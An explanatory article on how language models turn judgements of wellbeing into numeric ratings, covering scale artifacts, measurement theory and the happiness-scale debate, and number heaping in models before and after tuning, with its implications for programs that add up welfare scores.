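# Numeric scale artifacts in language model ratings

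## How a language model turns a judgement of wellbeing into a number

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers increasingly use them to give numerical ratings, such as how positive a film review is, how toxic an online comment is, or how acceptable an action in a moral dilemma is. The number depends on the case but also on the scale, including whether the top score is 7 or 100 and which words label the lowest score. Numeric scale artifacts are distortions in the ratings caused by the scale. They matter most when someone does arithmetic with the ratings, as in a program that scores an action's effect on each person's wellbeing and adds up the scores.

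Such a program might send a model the following prompt:

> Rate how the action affects the tenant's wellbeing on a scale from 0 (makes her life much worse) to 10 (makes her life much better), where 5 means no effect. Answer only with the number.
>
> Action: In January a landlord repairs the broken heating in a tenant's flat.
>
> Rating:

Software first splits this text into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and produces. A short word is usually one token, but the number of tokens in a numeral can vary between model families. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Llama-3 has a single token for 10, while Gemma and Qwen use two. Llama-3 therefore produces the top score on this scale in one step, while the other two models take two steps.

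From the tokens the model computes a raw value, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits u into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that leaves the probabilities unchanged at 1 and shifts them toward the most likely options below 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through this step with four candidate words. If four ratings replace those words, then at τ = 1 the rating 8 has a probability of 0.44, 7 has 0.33, 9 has 0.15 and 6 has 0.08. The probability of 8 rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1.

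The software then chooses one token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one, so the tenant gets an 8 every time. Under random sampling, it draws a token according to the probabilities, and at τ = 1 a third of the runs give a 7. Some researchers instead average the allowed scores, weighted by their probabilities, which here gives about 7.7.

An ordinary program then processes the model's output. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models return their scores in JSON, a common format for structured data. Their program extracted each score and converted it to a range of 1 to 7 by linear rescaling, which means multiplying by one fixed number and adding another. The tenant's 8 out of 10 would become 5.8.

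A language model rates wellbeing by predicting a number as the next token. Jurafsky and Martin describe how a model can classify the sentiment of a sentence by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token, and a rating works the same way with numbers as the candidates. No separate step measures wellbeing and then looks up the matching number, so anything in the prompt that makes an 8 more probable than a 7 raises the score, whether or not it has to do with wellbeing. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and some prompts require it. The prompts in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), for example, call for a detailed argument before the score. The model then predicts the number from both the prompt and the reasoning, but still as a token.

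### The parts of a rating prompt

Much of the tenant prompt describes the rating scale. It sets a range of 0 to 10, labels the endpoints, and defines the midpoint, 5, as "no effect", which makes it the neutral point as well. It includes an instruction about the form of the answer. Many prompts also contain scored examples.

Real prompts combine these parts in different ways. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, how pleasant everyday activities are. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reuses questions about single words that psychologists had asked people, and *Machine individuality* (2026) addresses the model as a participant in a psychology experiment.

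| Prompt | What the model rates | Range | Endpoint labels | Labels in between | Form of the answer | Example scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Pleasantness of an activity | 1 to 10 | Very unpleasant, very pleasant | None | Follows the examples | 7, 5, 3, 8, 2 |
| *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* | Moral acceptability of a decision | 1 to 7 | Completely unacceptable, completely acceptable | 4 is neither | Argument, then score | None |
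| *Psycholinguistic Word Features* | How arousing a word is | 1 to 9 | Very unarousing, very arousing | Midpoint is moderate | Number only | None |
| *Machine individuality* | How positive a word is | 0 to 3 | Not positive, strongly positive | Every point | Number only | None |

In the moral prompt, the midpoint of 4 lies between two opposites, but in the arousal prompt the midpoint stands for a moderate amount of one thing. A model can confuse these two meanings. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for toxicity ratings from -3 to 3 and converted them to a scale of 1 to 7, the scores were on average 0.31 points higher than human ratings. They suspect that 0 carries the meaning "neutral". If so, a harmless comment tends to get a 0 where it should get a -3, and that 0 becomes a 4 after conversion.

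A scale artifact is a change in score caused by the scale's range, labels, midpoint, instructions or examples while the case stays the same. To find one, a researcher keeps the description of the case fixed, varies one part of the scale and converts the scores to a common range. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) does this with sixteen scales and five models, and calls the effect "scale sensitivity". On material about politics, sentiment and toxicity, changing one element of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the full range on average. About a fifth of the texts moved between the bottom, middle and top thirds of the range.

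Some of that movement is rounding. After rescaling, an integer scale from 1 to 3 allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. Even a flawless rater's ratings, if its judgements were spread evenly over the range, would shift by 0.125 on average between a very fine scale and this one. The average over all of Jo and colleagues' comparisons therefore does not separate the distortion the models add from rounding.

Random sampling and framing effects can both be mistaken for scale artifacts. Under random sampling, the same prompt can give a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence of an artifact. A framing effect is a change in score caused by the wording of the case, and it would remain on any scale. For example, a model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained to output a utility gave 0.2 to a cup that is half full and -1.7 to one that is half empty.

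Errors are harder to identify when the endpoint labels change, because the ratings should change too. If the bottom of the scale changes from "a bad day" to "the worst possible life", a competent rater should give a broken boiler a higher number than before. Only the change beyond what the new labels justify is an error, and deciding how much they justify also requires a judgement about wellbeing.

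### Why spacing matters to an act utilitarian program

Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare across everyone it affects. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which treats moral theories as kinds of computation, identifies adding welfare across many people as the theory's defining commitment. In 2004, Anderson and colleagues proposed a program for hedonic act utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes the program as multiplying the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, for each available act. A language model could supply the intensities.

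Suppose a landlord with three tenants can afford either to repair the heating in one flat or to repaint all three. On a scale where 5 means no effect, a sound measure would score the repair at 10 for the first tenant and 5 for the other two, and the painting at 6, 6 and 7. The repair has the higher total, 20 to 19. If the model compresses the top of the scale, so that the 10 becomes an 8 and the other scores stay the same, the repair's total falls to 18 and the landlord chooses to repaint.

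The model has ranked every effect correctly, with the repair still at the top, so a test that checked only the order of the scores would not detect a mistake. But the step from 7 to 8 has to represent a much larger gain than the step from 6 to 7, and adding scores is valid only if equal steps mean equal gains. Multiplying by duration makes the problem worse, because an error in the intensity of a long-lasting effect grows with every month the program counts.

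### A utility function learned from comparisons

In their main experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues instead made an early attempt to teach a language model a utility function. They used the utilitarian part of their ETHICS dataset, which contains more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, commonsense morality and utilitarianism. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote pairs of scenarios and said which was more pleasant for the person in them, from the standpoint of a typical American. One pair compares eating a sour apple with eating a laundry pod. Seven other workers then ranked each set of scenarios, and the researchers kept the set if a majority agreed with the original order. About 23,000 pairs remained.

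Hendrycks and colleagues gave two reasons why nobody attached a number to any scenario. First, utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, so stretching them or shifting them all together does not change their content. Second, a coarse numeric scale would make it hard to label scenarios that are about equally good.

The model U reads one scenario at a time and outputs a number. Training lowers the following loss for each pair in which workers found s1 more pleasant than s2:

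loss = -log σ(U(s1) - U(s2)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x))

Only the difference between the two outputs enters the formula. If it is 0, the loss is 0.69; if it is 2, the loss is 0.13. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whether the pair differs slightly or enormously in wellbeing, because the label records only their order. The test also scored only the order. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, ordered 81.9% of the test pairs correctly and 67.4% of a harder set, where guessing would give 50%. Models have improved a lot since 2020, but a higher score on this test would still show only that a model orders more pairs correctly.

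The distances between learned utilities may not match differences in welfare. RoBERTa-large, another of the trained models, gave 8.8 to "I saved 1,000 peoples' lives today" and 9.338 to the same sentence with a million lives. A gap of about half a point may be reasonable as an estimate of how much more pleasant the rescuer's day was, but it is far too small as an estimate of total welfare, since a thousand times as many people survive. The model also gave 15.2 to winning $100,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101, which is wrong on any interpretation.

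Unlike a prompted rating, a utility function of this kind has no range, endpoint labels or example scores that could distort it. With both methods, though, it is uncertain whether equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in wellbeing. Hendrycks and colleagues used both methods in the same paper. They did not train GPT-3 on the pairs, so they had it rate each scenario with the 1 to 10 prompt in the table above. They called the prompt's five example scores "somewhat arbitrary", but GPT-3 still ordered 73.7% of the ordinary test pairs correctly.

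Researchers still use the dataset, now often as a direct question. *Where Paths Split* (2026) presents two situations and asks which is more pleasant from a utilitarian perspective. Whether the answers concern wellbeing is open to dispute. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, point out that only hedonist utilitarianism is about pleasantness. The two, who trained as academic philosophers, also relabelled 100 randomly chosen utilitarian prompts. They disagreed with the workers' ranking in 19% of the pairs and found that 17% of the prompts needed more context.

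### Evidence from other rating tasks

Most experiments on scale artifacts used summaries, sentiment, toxicity, survey questions or single words instead of wellbeing, for which human ratings are harder to get. Some of their findings should apply to wellbeing ratings, because in both cases the model's last step is to predict a number after a text that sets out a scale.

Jo and colleagues tested whether detailed rubrics reduce the shifts in scores. Rubrics should help if the shifts occur because the prompt leaves the criteria vague, but should make little difference if they occur because of the way a model maps a judgement onto numbers. The rubrics did not reduce the shifts, which favours the mapping as the cause. If so, there is no obvious reason for the problem to be limited to film reviews.

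The effect may not be the same size for wellbeing, since it also depends on what is being rated. In the same experiments, toxicity scores moved more than scores for sentiment or political leaning. Sentiment is probably a better guide to wellbeing than toxicity, because sentiment and effects on wellbeing can both be positive or negative, with a neutral point between, while toxicity runs from none to a lot. Ratings of emotional valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant something is, are closer still, and models can do well at them. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's valence ratings of a set of photographs correlated with human ratings at 0.89. But the correlation can be high even when a model squeezes ratings together at the ends of the scale, and harms to wellbeing include things far worse than most photographs or film reviews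 show.

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts such as their income and health. The errors were largest for the least satisfied people and rose again for the most satisfied. Ordinary statistical regressions, which involve no prompt or tokens, showed a weaker version of the same pattern, so at least part of it probably reflects how little such facts reveal about an unusual life. Measuring the scale's contribution would require changing the scale for the same people.

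## What a number must satisfy before ratings can be added up

The sum of a model's ratings is meaningful only if the ratings form the right kind of scale. A similar question arose about human sensation in 1932, when the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether sensation could be measured. After years of debate, its 19 members still disagreed. One member said any numerical law of sensation was meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations.

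Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and that different rules permit different arithmetic. The arithmetic a set of numbers permits depends on which changes one could make to all of them without losing anything they represent.

| Scale | Example | Changes that preserve its meaning | What one can compare |
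|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers of football players | Any swap of one number for another | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Anything that keeps the order | Greater or less, medians |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Differences, means |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive number | Ratios |

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the principle with units of length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about lengths should be the same in both. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so the principle excludes the conclusion that one is "twice as hot" as the other. It allows the conclusion that one week was warmer on average than another, because that is true in both units.

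An ordinal measure allows much more drastic changes because its numbers carry only the order. The values 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be 1, 2 and 50, and a comparison of averages that holds with the first set may fail with the second. Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, often with useful results. He did not want to ban this, but he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

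A cardinal measure is at least an interval scale, and building one requires a way to establish that two intervals are equal. For temperature, scientists treated equal expansions in volume as equal intervals. The tenant prompt provides no such method for wellbeing. It defines 0, 5 and 10 but not how much better an 8 is than a 7. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a survey of work on the subject since 1950, concedes that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychological phenomena, but rejects the conclusion that sound psychological measurement is impossible.

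### Spacing and the neutral point

Suppose act A raises one person's wellbeing by 9 units and another's by 1, while act B raises each person's by 4.5. Act A has the larger total, 10 to 9, so an act utilitarian program should choose it. If a model scores every gain as its square root, A's gains score 3 and 1, and B's score about 2.12 each. The scores still rank individual gains correctly, but B now has the larger total, 4.24 to 4.

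The square root shrinks large gains more than small ones, so it counts against acts that concentrate their benefits on a few people. An observer might therefore think the program is egalitarian. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) warn against a similar confusion in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* They distinguish the moral choice to give extra weight to the unhappy from the spacing of a scale, which is a factual matter of how much happiness each answer represents.

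A model that scores a gain of x as 2x + 5 does less damage. Act A then gets 23 and 7, B gets 14 twice, and A stays ahead by 30 to 28. In general, if a program adds up scores of the form ax + b for n people, the total is

Σ(ax + b) = aΣx + nb

If a is positive, the first part orders the acts correctly. The second part is the same for both acts if they affect the same number of people.

When acts affect different numbers of people, nb can determine which act scores highest. One gain of 10 scores 25. Two gains of 4 score 13 each, or 26 together, so the act with the smaller total gain scores higher. This happens because each extra person adds 5 points regardless of wellbeing. An act that harmed thirty people by 2 units each would score 1 point per person, or 30 in total, which is higher than either of the other acts.

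To correct this, the program has to subtract the neutral point, which here is 5, from every score before adding. The single gain then counts as 20, the two smaller gains together count as 16, and the harm to thirty people counts as -120. In Stevens's terms, this requires a ratio scale of gains and losses, with a true zero instead of a conventional one. Stevens thought psychologists seldom had to worry about a true zero, because attributes such as intelligence usually exist in amounts far above it. But effects on wellbeing lie on both sides of zero, so the program needs the true zero to distinguish help from harm.

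The neutral point also matters when a program multiplies scores by duration, as in the one Anderson and colleagues proposed. A gain of 4 that lasts three months is worth 12 units, and a gain of 1 that lasts ten months is worth 10. If each score x is recorded as 2x + 5 before multiplying, the products become 39 and 70, which reverses the order. Subtracting 5 from each recorded score before multiplying gives 24 and 20, which restores it.

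A program could avoid part of the problem by rating the same list of people under every act, including people the act doesn't affect. The act with the single gain of 10 would then also include a bystander's 5 and would win by 30 to 26. This works even if nobody knows the neutral score, provided the model gives every unaffected person the same score. It does not help with durations or with acts that change who will exist.

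The neutral point in the prompt may also differ from the one in the model's ratings. Suppose 5 means no effect, but the model tends to give a 6 to actions that change nothing. Subtracting 5 from each rating then leaves one point of false benefit per person, which adds up to a thousand points for a thousand residents. A researcher can check for this by having the model rate actions that plainly affect nobody.

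### Four kinds of distortion

How much an error damages a sum depends on how the scores relate to the true gains. The table applies four distortions to acts A and B.

| Distortion | Rule in this example | Scores for A | Scores for B | Totals, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Score equals gain | 9, 1 | 4.5, 4.5 | 10 to 9 |
| Shift or stretch | 2x + 5 | 23, 7 | 14, 14 | 30 to 28 |
| Bend | Square root of x | 3, 1 | 2.12, 2.12 | 4 to 4.24 |
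| Merging | Every gain above 4 scores 5 | 5, 1 | 5, 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Case-dependent distortion | One person in B scores 1.5 too high | 9, 1 | 4.5, 6 | 10 to 10.5 |

A shift adds the same amount to every score, and a stretch multiplies every score by the same positive number. Knowing the scores for two cases of known size is enough to undo both. If a gain of 0 scores 5 and a gain of 10 scores 25, then a gain of x must score 2x + 5. A program choosing between acts rated on one scale needs only the score for a gain of 0, because a stretch multiplies every total equally and so doesn't change their order. It also needs the second score when it combines ratings from different scales or weighs them against something else, such as a cost in money.

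For this reason, even compression can be harmless. In the landlord's choice, the sound scores are 10, 5 and 5 for the repair and 6, 6 and 7 for the painting. If a model moves every score 40% of the way toward the neutral point, the repair gets 8, 5 and 5, the painting gets 5.6, 5.6 and 6.2, and the repair still wins by 18 to 17.4. But if the model can answer only in whole numbers, the compressed scores for the painting are so close together that they all round to 6, and the two acts tie at 18.

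A bend stretches some parts of the scale more than others while keeping the order. Anyone who knows the curve can reverse it, in this example by squaring each score. A researcher cannot work out the curve from rankings, because gains and their square roots rank in the same order. They need several cases of known size across the range, or reliable judgements about differences, such as whether moving from a cold flat to a warm one is a bigger improvement than moving from a shabby flat to a freshly painted one. Some comparison-based measures rely on such judgements.

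Heaping and an endpoint too close to the middle both cause merging, where different cases get the same score. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, points out that if a scale does not reach the realistic limits of what it measures, its end categories must also cover everything beyond them. No formula can determine whether a particular 5 stands for a gain of 4.5 or 9. Comparing the two cases directly could distinguish them, as could a finer scale if the model used it. For a large group, it may be enough to know the average gain behind each score. If the 5s stand for 6 units on average, counting each as 6 gives roughly the right total for a typical large group, but it could be badly wrong for two people.

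A case-dependent distortion gives different scores to cases that are equally good or bad. The difference might come from the topic, the phrasing, a number elsewhere in the prompt or a changing standard of comparison. In Plant's example, a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old who rate their health probably each compare themselves with people their own age.

Averaging more ratings reduces random errors but not systematic ones, a difference that Plant illustrates with thermometers. The average reading of many badly made thermometers approaches the true temperature if their errors are random, but not if they all err in the same direction. Averaging repeated runs of a model likewise reduces the effect of random sampling but leaves any error that all the runs share. To remove a shared error, a researcher has to know which feature of the case shifts the ratings and by how much.

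A formula that converts scores from one scale to another takes only the score as its input, so at best it can undo a shift, a stretch or a bend. It cannot separate different cases that received the same score, and it cannot correct a distortion that varies from case to case without more information about each case.

### The dispute over human happiness scales

Economists face the same problem when they survey people about how happy or satisfied they are, average the answers, and compare the averages between groups. According to Plant, the answers form a cardinal measure if every step on the scale stands for the same change in feeling (linearity) and a 7 stands for the same level in different people and at different times (comparability).

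Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that happiness surveys cannot establish which of two groups is happier on average. Someone who answers "very happy" may be slightly or immensely happier than someone who answers "pretty happy", because the survey doesn't limit how happy people who give the top answer can be. Without further assumptions, a three-answer question can show that one group is happier on average only if, among other things, nobody in that group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gives the highest. Real surveys practically never meet these conditions.

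Researchers therefore add an assumption, usually that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bond and Lang reply that if this curve fits the answers, so does any curve that results from transforming it without changing the order. One such transformation replaces each person's happiness h with exp(ch), where a larger c stretches the top of the scale more. If h has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

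exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The spread of happiness, σ, now affects the average, so a group with a lower mean but more variation can overtake the other. Suppose one group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has 0.9 and 1.2. The first group is happier on the original scale, but with c = 1 the averages become about 4.5 and 5.1, so the second group is happier. The ranking of individuals is unchanged, and everyone would still give the same survey answer.

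The transformed scale is not especially far-fetched. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2018), an empirical appendix to the later paper, uses American incomes as a reference point. The mean income lies at the 74th percentile because a few very high incomes pull it up. In the example above, the transformed means lie at about the 69th and 73rd percentiles, so happiness would be less skewed than income. The appendix re-examines nine well-known topics, including how happiness relates to age, marriage and disability, and finds that transformations of this family can reverse the standard results. Where the data allowed, Bond and Lang also tested the assumption that different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way, and rejected it every time.

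Fabian et al. (2024) separate two arguments in Bond and Lang's work. The first is that answers carry only an order, which allows for a bend. The second is that people who give the same answer can differ in their underlying satisfaction, as in merging. It matters which argument a reversal depends on, because Kaiser and Vendrik show that relabelling the answers can reverse a result only if a change raises happiness in one part of the population and lowers it in another.

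Their example is income and happiness in the United States from 1973 to 2006. As income per person grew, the share of "very happy" people fell, but so did the share of "not too happy" people. With the answers coded 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. It would have risen if the codes had made the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". No choice of numbers made the rise statistically significant, although the original fall was not significant either. Bond and Lang did find a significant reversal, mainly because their method also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer.

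Kaiser and Vendrik's condition suggests a check for a program that rates the same people under two acts. The program sorts each act's scores from highest to lowest and compares them position by position. Scores of 9 and 5 beat scores of 7 and 4 however the scale is bent, because they are higher in both positions. The result is less certain when scores tie. If the scores are 10 and 5 against 10 and 4, the second act's 10 might stand for a much larger gain than the first's. Acts A and B fail the check because A contains both the largest gain and the smallest. The landlord's choice also fails, because the repair is ahead for one tenant and behind for the other two. If Bond and Lang are right, a model's ratings cannot settle choices like these, which trade a large benefit to one person against small benefits to several.

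Defenders of happiness scales mostly accept the mathematics but argue that people space their answers fairly evenly. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) looks for evidence in what people do after rating their satisfaction. The study followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia and compared their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health in one year with whether they had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next. A single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of social and economic variables in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often by a small margin.

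The shape of the relationship is more relevant to spacing. The probability of leaving fell almost linearly as satisfaction rose, and allowing for curves improved the predictions little. Similar patterns appeared in four areas of life and three countries, on scales of different lengths. That would be a strange coincidence if people spaced their answers very unevenly.

However, this line does not prove that the ratings are evenly spaced. It would also be straight if people's answers and their readiness to leave both curved in the same way relative to how satisfied they actually are. Kaiser and Oswald also report some curvature, and they find that a straight line fits best where most of the answers lie, such as between 7 and 10 in Germany and Australia. There are fewer data on deep dissatisfaction, which matters most when a program adds up serious harms.

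A similar test for a model would compare its ratings of events with an independent measure of how much those events matter to people, such as what people would give up to avoid them. A nearly straight line when the ratings are plotted against that measure would support adding them up, at least within the range tested.

Plant offers a reason to expect even spacing. Survey respondents want others to understand them but have no chance to agree on how to use the scale, so their best strategy is to use it as they expect everyone else to. Plant draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw conversation as cooperation, and on the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied the focal points people converge on when they cannot communicate. Plant argues that the focal points for a rating scale are equal steps between the numbers and endpoints at the realistic limits of the thing rated. A respondent who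 used a logarithmic scale could not expect anyone to guess it.

He also cites evidence that people behave this way. In one study, people rated their own height between "very short" and "very tall", and the ratings were effectively a linear function of their measured height. In another, people reported their feelings twice, a week apart, and the reports changed by about the same amount at every level. If a 10 stood for a thousand times as much happiness as a 7, the reported changes near the top should have been far smaller. On comparability, researchers asked people in several European countries to rate the same descriptions of lives, then used the answers to correct the national averages. Denmark fell from first place to third, but the average correction was only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

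Plant concludes that Bond and Lang describe what would follow if people used scales very unevenly, but do not show that people use them that way. He treats cardinality as a matter of degree. He thinks the evidence does not rule out small departures from it, but that correcting for any that exist would change few, if any, of the field's conclusions.

Plant's argument could partly apply to language models. He thinks respondents absorb the convention with the language rather than reason their way to the focal points, so a model trained on human text might acquire it too, without any wish to be understood. But his argument also relies on random differences between many respondents cancelling out. A single model that rates a thousand people is more like one respondent than a thousand, so its peculiarities recur in every score. A rater who followed the convention would also keep each case at the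 same relative position when the scale's range changes. The shifts that Jo and colleagues measured are some evidence that models don't do this, although rounding accounts for part of the shifts.

Even if the defenders are right about people, a program that adds up wellbeing may need more accurate spacing than happiness research does. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* reports new experiments in which people used scales only mildly unevenly, and recalculates over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers to see how much uneven spacing would change them. The direction and statistical significance of the effects largely held up, but their relative sizes did not, and even modest unevenness substantially changed the trade-offs they implied. That is acceptable for a researcher who only wants to know whether unemployment makes people less satisfied, but not for a program that weighs one tenant's heating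 against three tenants' fresh paint, because its choice depends on the relative sizes of the effects.

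## Observed score distributions and the numbers models prefer

The simplest way to study how a model uses a scale is to collect many ratings and count how often each number occurs. If a model can give any whole number from 0 to 100 but often answers 70, 75 or 80 and almost never 71 or 78, its scores show heaping. Counting requires only the model's answers, so it works with any commercial chatbot.

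Counting how often a model gives each score doesn't show why some scores are common. If a model rates a thousand boiler repairs and gives every one an 8, the repairs may be equally good. Latent number bias is a tendency to produce some numbers more than others regardless of what the model is rating. To show it, a researcher can compare the scores with independent ratings of the cases, collect a second set of scores for the same cases, or ask the model for a random number with no case to rate.

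In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades clustered on multiples of 5, and the most common was 65, as it was in their tests with other datasets. Essay quality does not come in steps of five, so it would not explain why 65 was far more common than 64 or 66, although a large share of mediocre essays could explain a cluster in the sixties. Teachers may well favour the same numbers, but the study reports no human grades for comparison.

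### Heaping in newer models

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found heaping in models' stated confidence in their own answers. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 for 68% of its answers, and GPT-5.2's most frequent rating was 95, at 42%.

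On average the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers. Dai and Wang also calculated the entropy of the ratings, a measure of how much information they carry. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally common answers, 2 bits for four, and 6.66 bits if a model uses all 101 numbers equally often. The models' ratings had an entropy of 0.95 to 1.88 bits, about the same as a scale with two to four equally used answers.

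Confidence ratings are easier to check than wellbeing ratings because the researchers know which answers are correct. When Gemini stated a confidence of 100, it was right 79% of the time. This gap could come from ordinary overconfidence rather than a preference for the number 100.

A more extreme example comes from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. All 15 of its scores that the study compared with other graders' scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. In a larger set of 150 scores, the only other values were a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s. The larger set averaged 5.03, which looks like a normal grade, although the model never gave a 5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so nobody would have noticed the problem from one essay's grade and justification.

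The evidence on wellbeing is less direct. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) had six current models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 survey respondents from 1 to 10, but it reports only how widely the predictions spread, not how often each number occurred. Among people at the same income level, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 for the respondents' own answers and 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions. If Luna's predictions roughly followed a bell curve, three neighbouring numbers would cover about nine tenths of them. Ordinary regressions also produced some of this compression, so it does not establish that Luna is biased toward particular numbers.

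*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* used a prompt meant to prevent heaping in pleasantness ratings. It told the models to use the full range "rather than relying on only a few points". GPT-4o's ratings of photographs were then distributed much like human ratings. There was no comparison run without the instruction, so it is unclear whether the instruction helped.

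Scores can also bunch together because of how a model judges the cases. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. For all nine post-trained models, the ratings rose more and more slowly as the amounts grew. The study describes this with curves in which the rating depends on the amount raised to a power below 1, as in a square root. With a power of 0.88, the standard estimate from human choices, doubling a gain raises the rating by 84%, and the models' curves were flatter. Large gains would therefore often share a whole-number score even if the model had no favourite numbers. Whether that is an error depends on how much pleasure the extra pounds would give.

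### Keeping the cases fixed

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models score the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores across the 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 models gave scores mostly near 10. Because the models scored the same solutions, the difference must come from the models rather than the solutions.

Keeping the model fixed as well and changing the scale is more informative. Dai and Wang repeated their experiment with unusual ranges such as 0 to 73. On this scale, 77% of GPT-5.2's answers were still multiples of 5, which make up only a fifth of the available numbers. If the model's frequent 95 expressed a definite level of confidence, it should have become about 69. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share of multiples of 5 was 58%, though this result is harder to interpret because some models often gave numbers outside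 the range. The preference for multiples of 5 was weaker on unusual scales but still strong.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 answers to mathematics, science, programming and writing tasks on several scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 79% of cases, so on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 most answers should have received 7.2. Instead, the most common score was 7.0, at 59%. After linear rescaling to a 0–100 scale, a 7.0 becomes 80, so many answers lost a fifth of the range because the maximum was an unusual number. Roundness is only part of the explanation, since the most common score on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7 was 4.6, which is no rounder than 4.7.

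### Before and after tuning

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning) and toward responses that people prefer (preference tuning). Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether this tuning causes heaping. They compared four small open models, Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2, before and after tuning. The models rated translations in seven language pairs, corrections of grammatical errors, and the difficulty of words, all from 0 to 9. The researchers averaged ten sampled scores for each case.

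The tuned models' translation scores clustered around 8. Their distributions looked much alike for most language pairs, although the human scores for those pairs were distributed quite differently. The untuned models' scores varied more.

Sato and colleagues measured the clustering by kurtosis. For scores x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

K = average of ((x - μ)/σ)⁴ - 3

Kurtosis is high when almost all scores are the same and a few differ. It is 0 for a bell curve, about -1.2 for scores spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 47 when 98% of scores are 8 and the rest are split equally between 7 and 9. On English-to-German translations, tuning raised the kurtosis of Gemma's scores from 0.27 to 128.17 and of Mistral's from 0.41 to 52.92, compared with 1.48 for the human scores.

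Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar and in 30 of 36 on word difficulty, but in only 15 of 28 on translation. For translations from Nepali and Sinhala, kurtosis fell in three of the four models. Sato and colleagues suggest that these languages are rare in the tuning data, so tuning may have affected them less.

Kurtosis is also an incomplete measure of heaping. If a model gave 3.5 to half the essays and 7.5 to the other half, much as Claude Haiku did, the kurtosis would be -2, the lowest possible value. Some of the drops in kurtosis after tuning could therefore come from scores concentrated on two numbers.

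Averaging ten scores makes the untuned models' results harder to interpret. Sato and colleagues note that these models follow instructions poorly and may produce almost random scores. Averages of ten random scores form roughly a bell curve, even if each score is one of only a few numbers. The low kurtosis before tuning is therefore not evidence that the untuned models used the scale evenly, but the comparison still shows that, on many tasks, a tuned model returns nearly the same average for very different cases.

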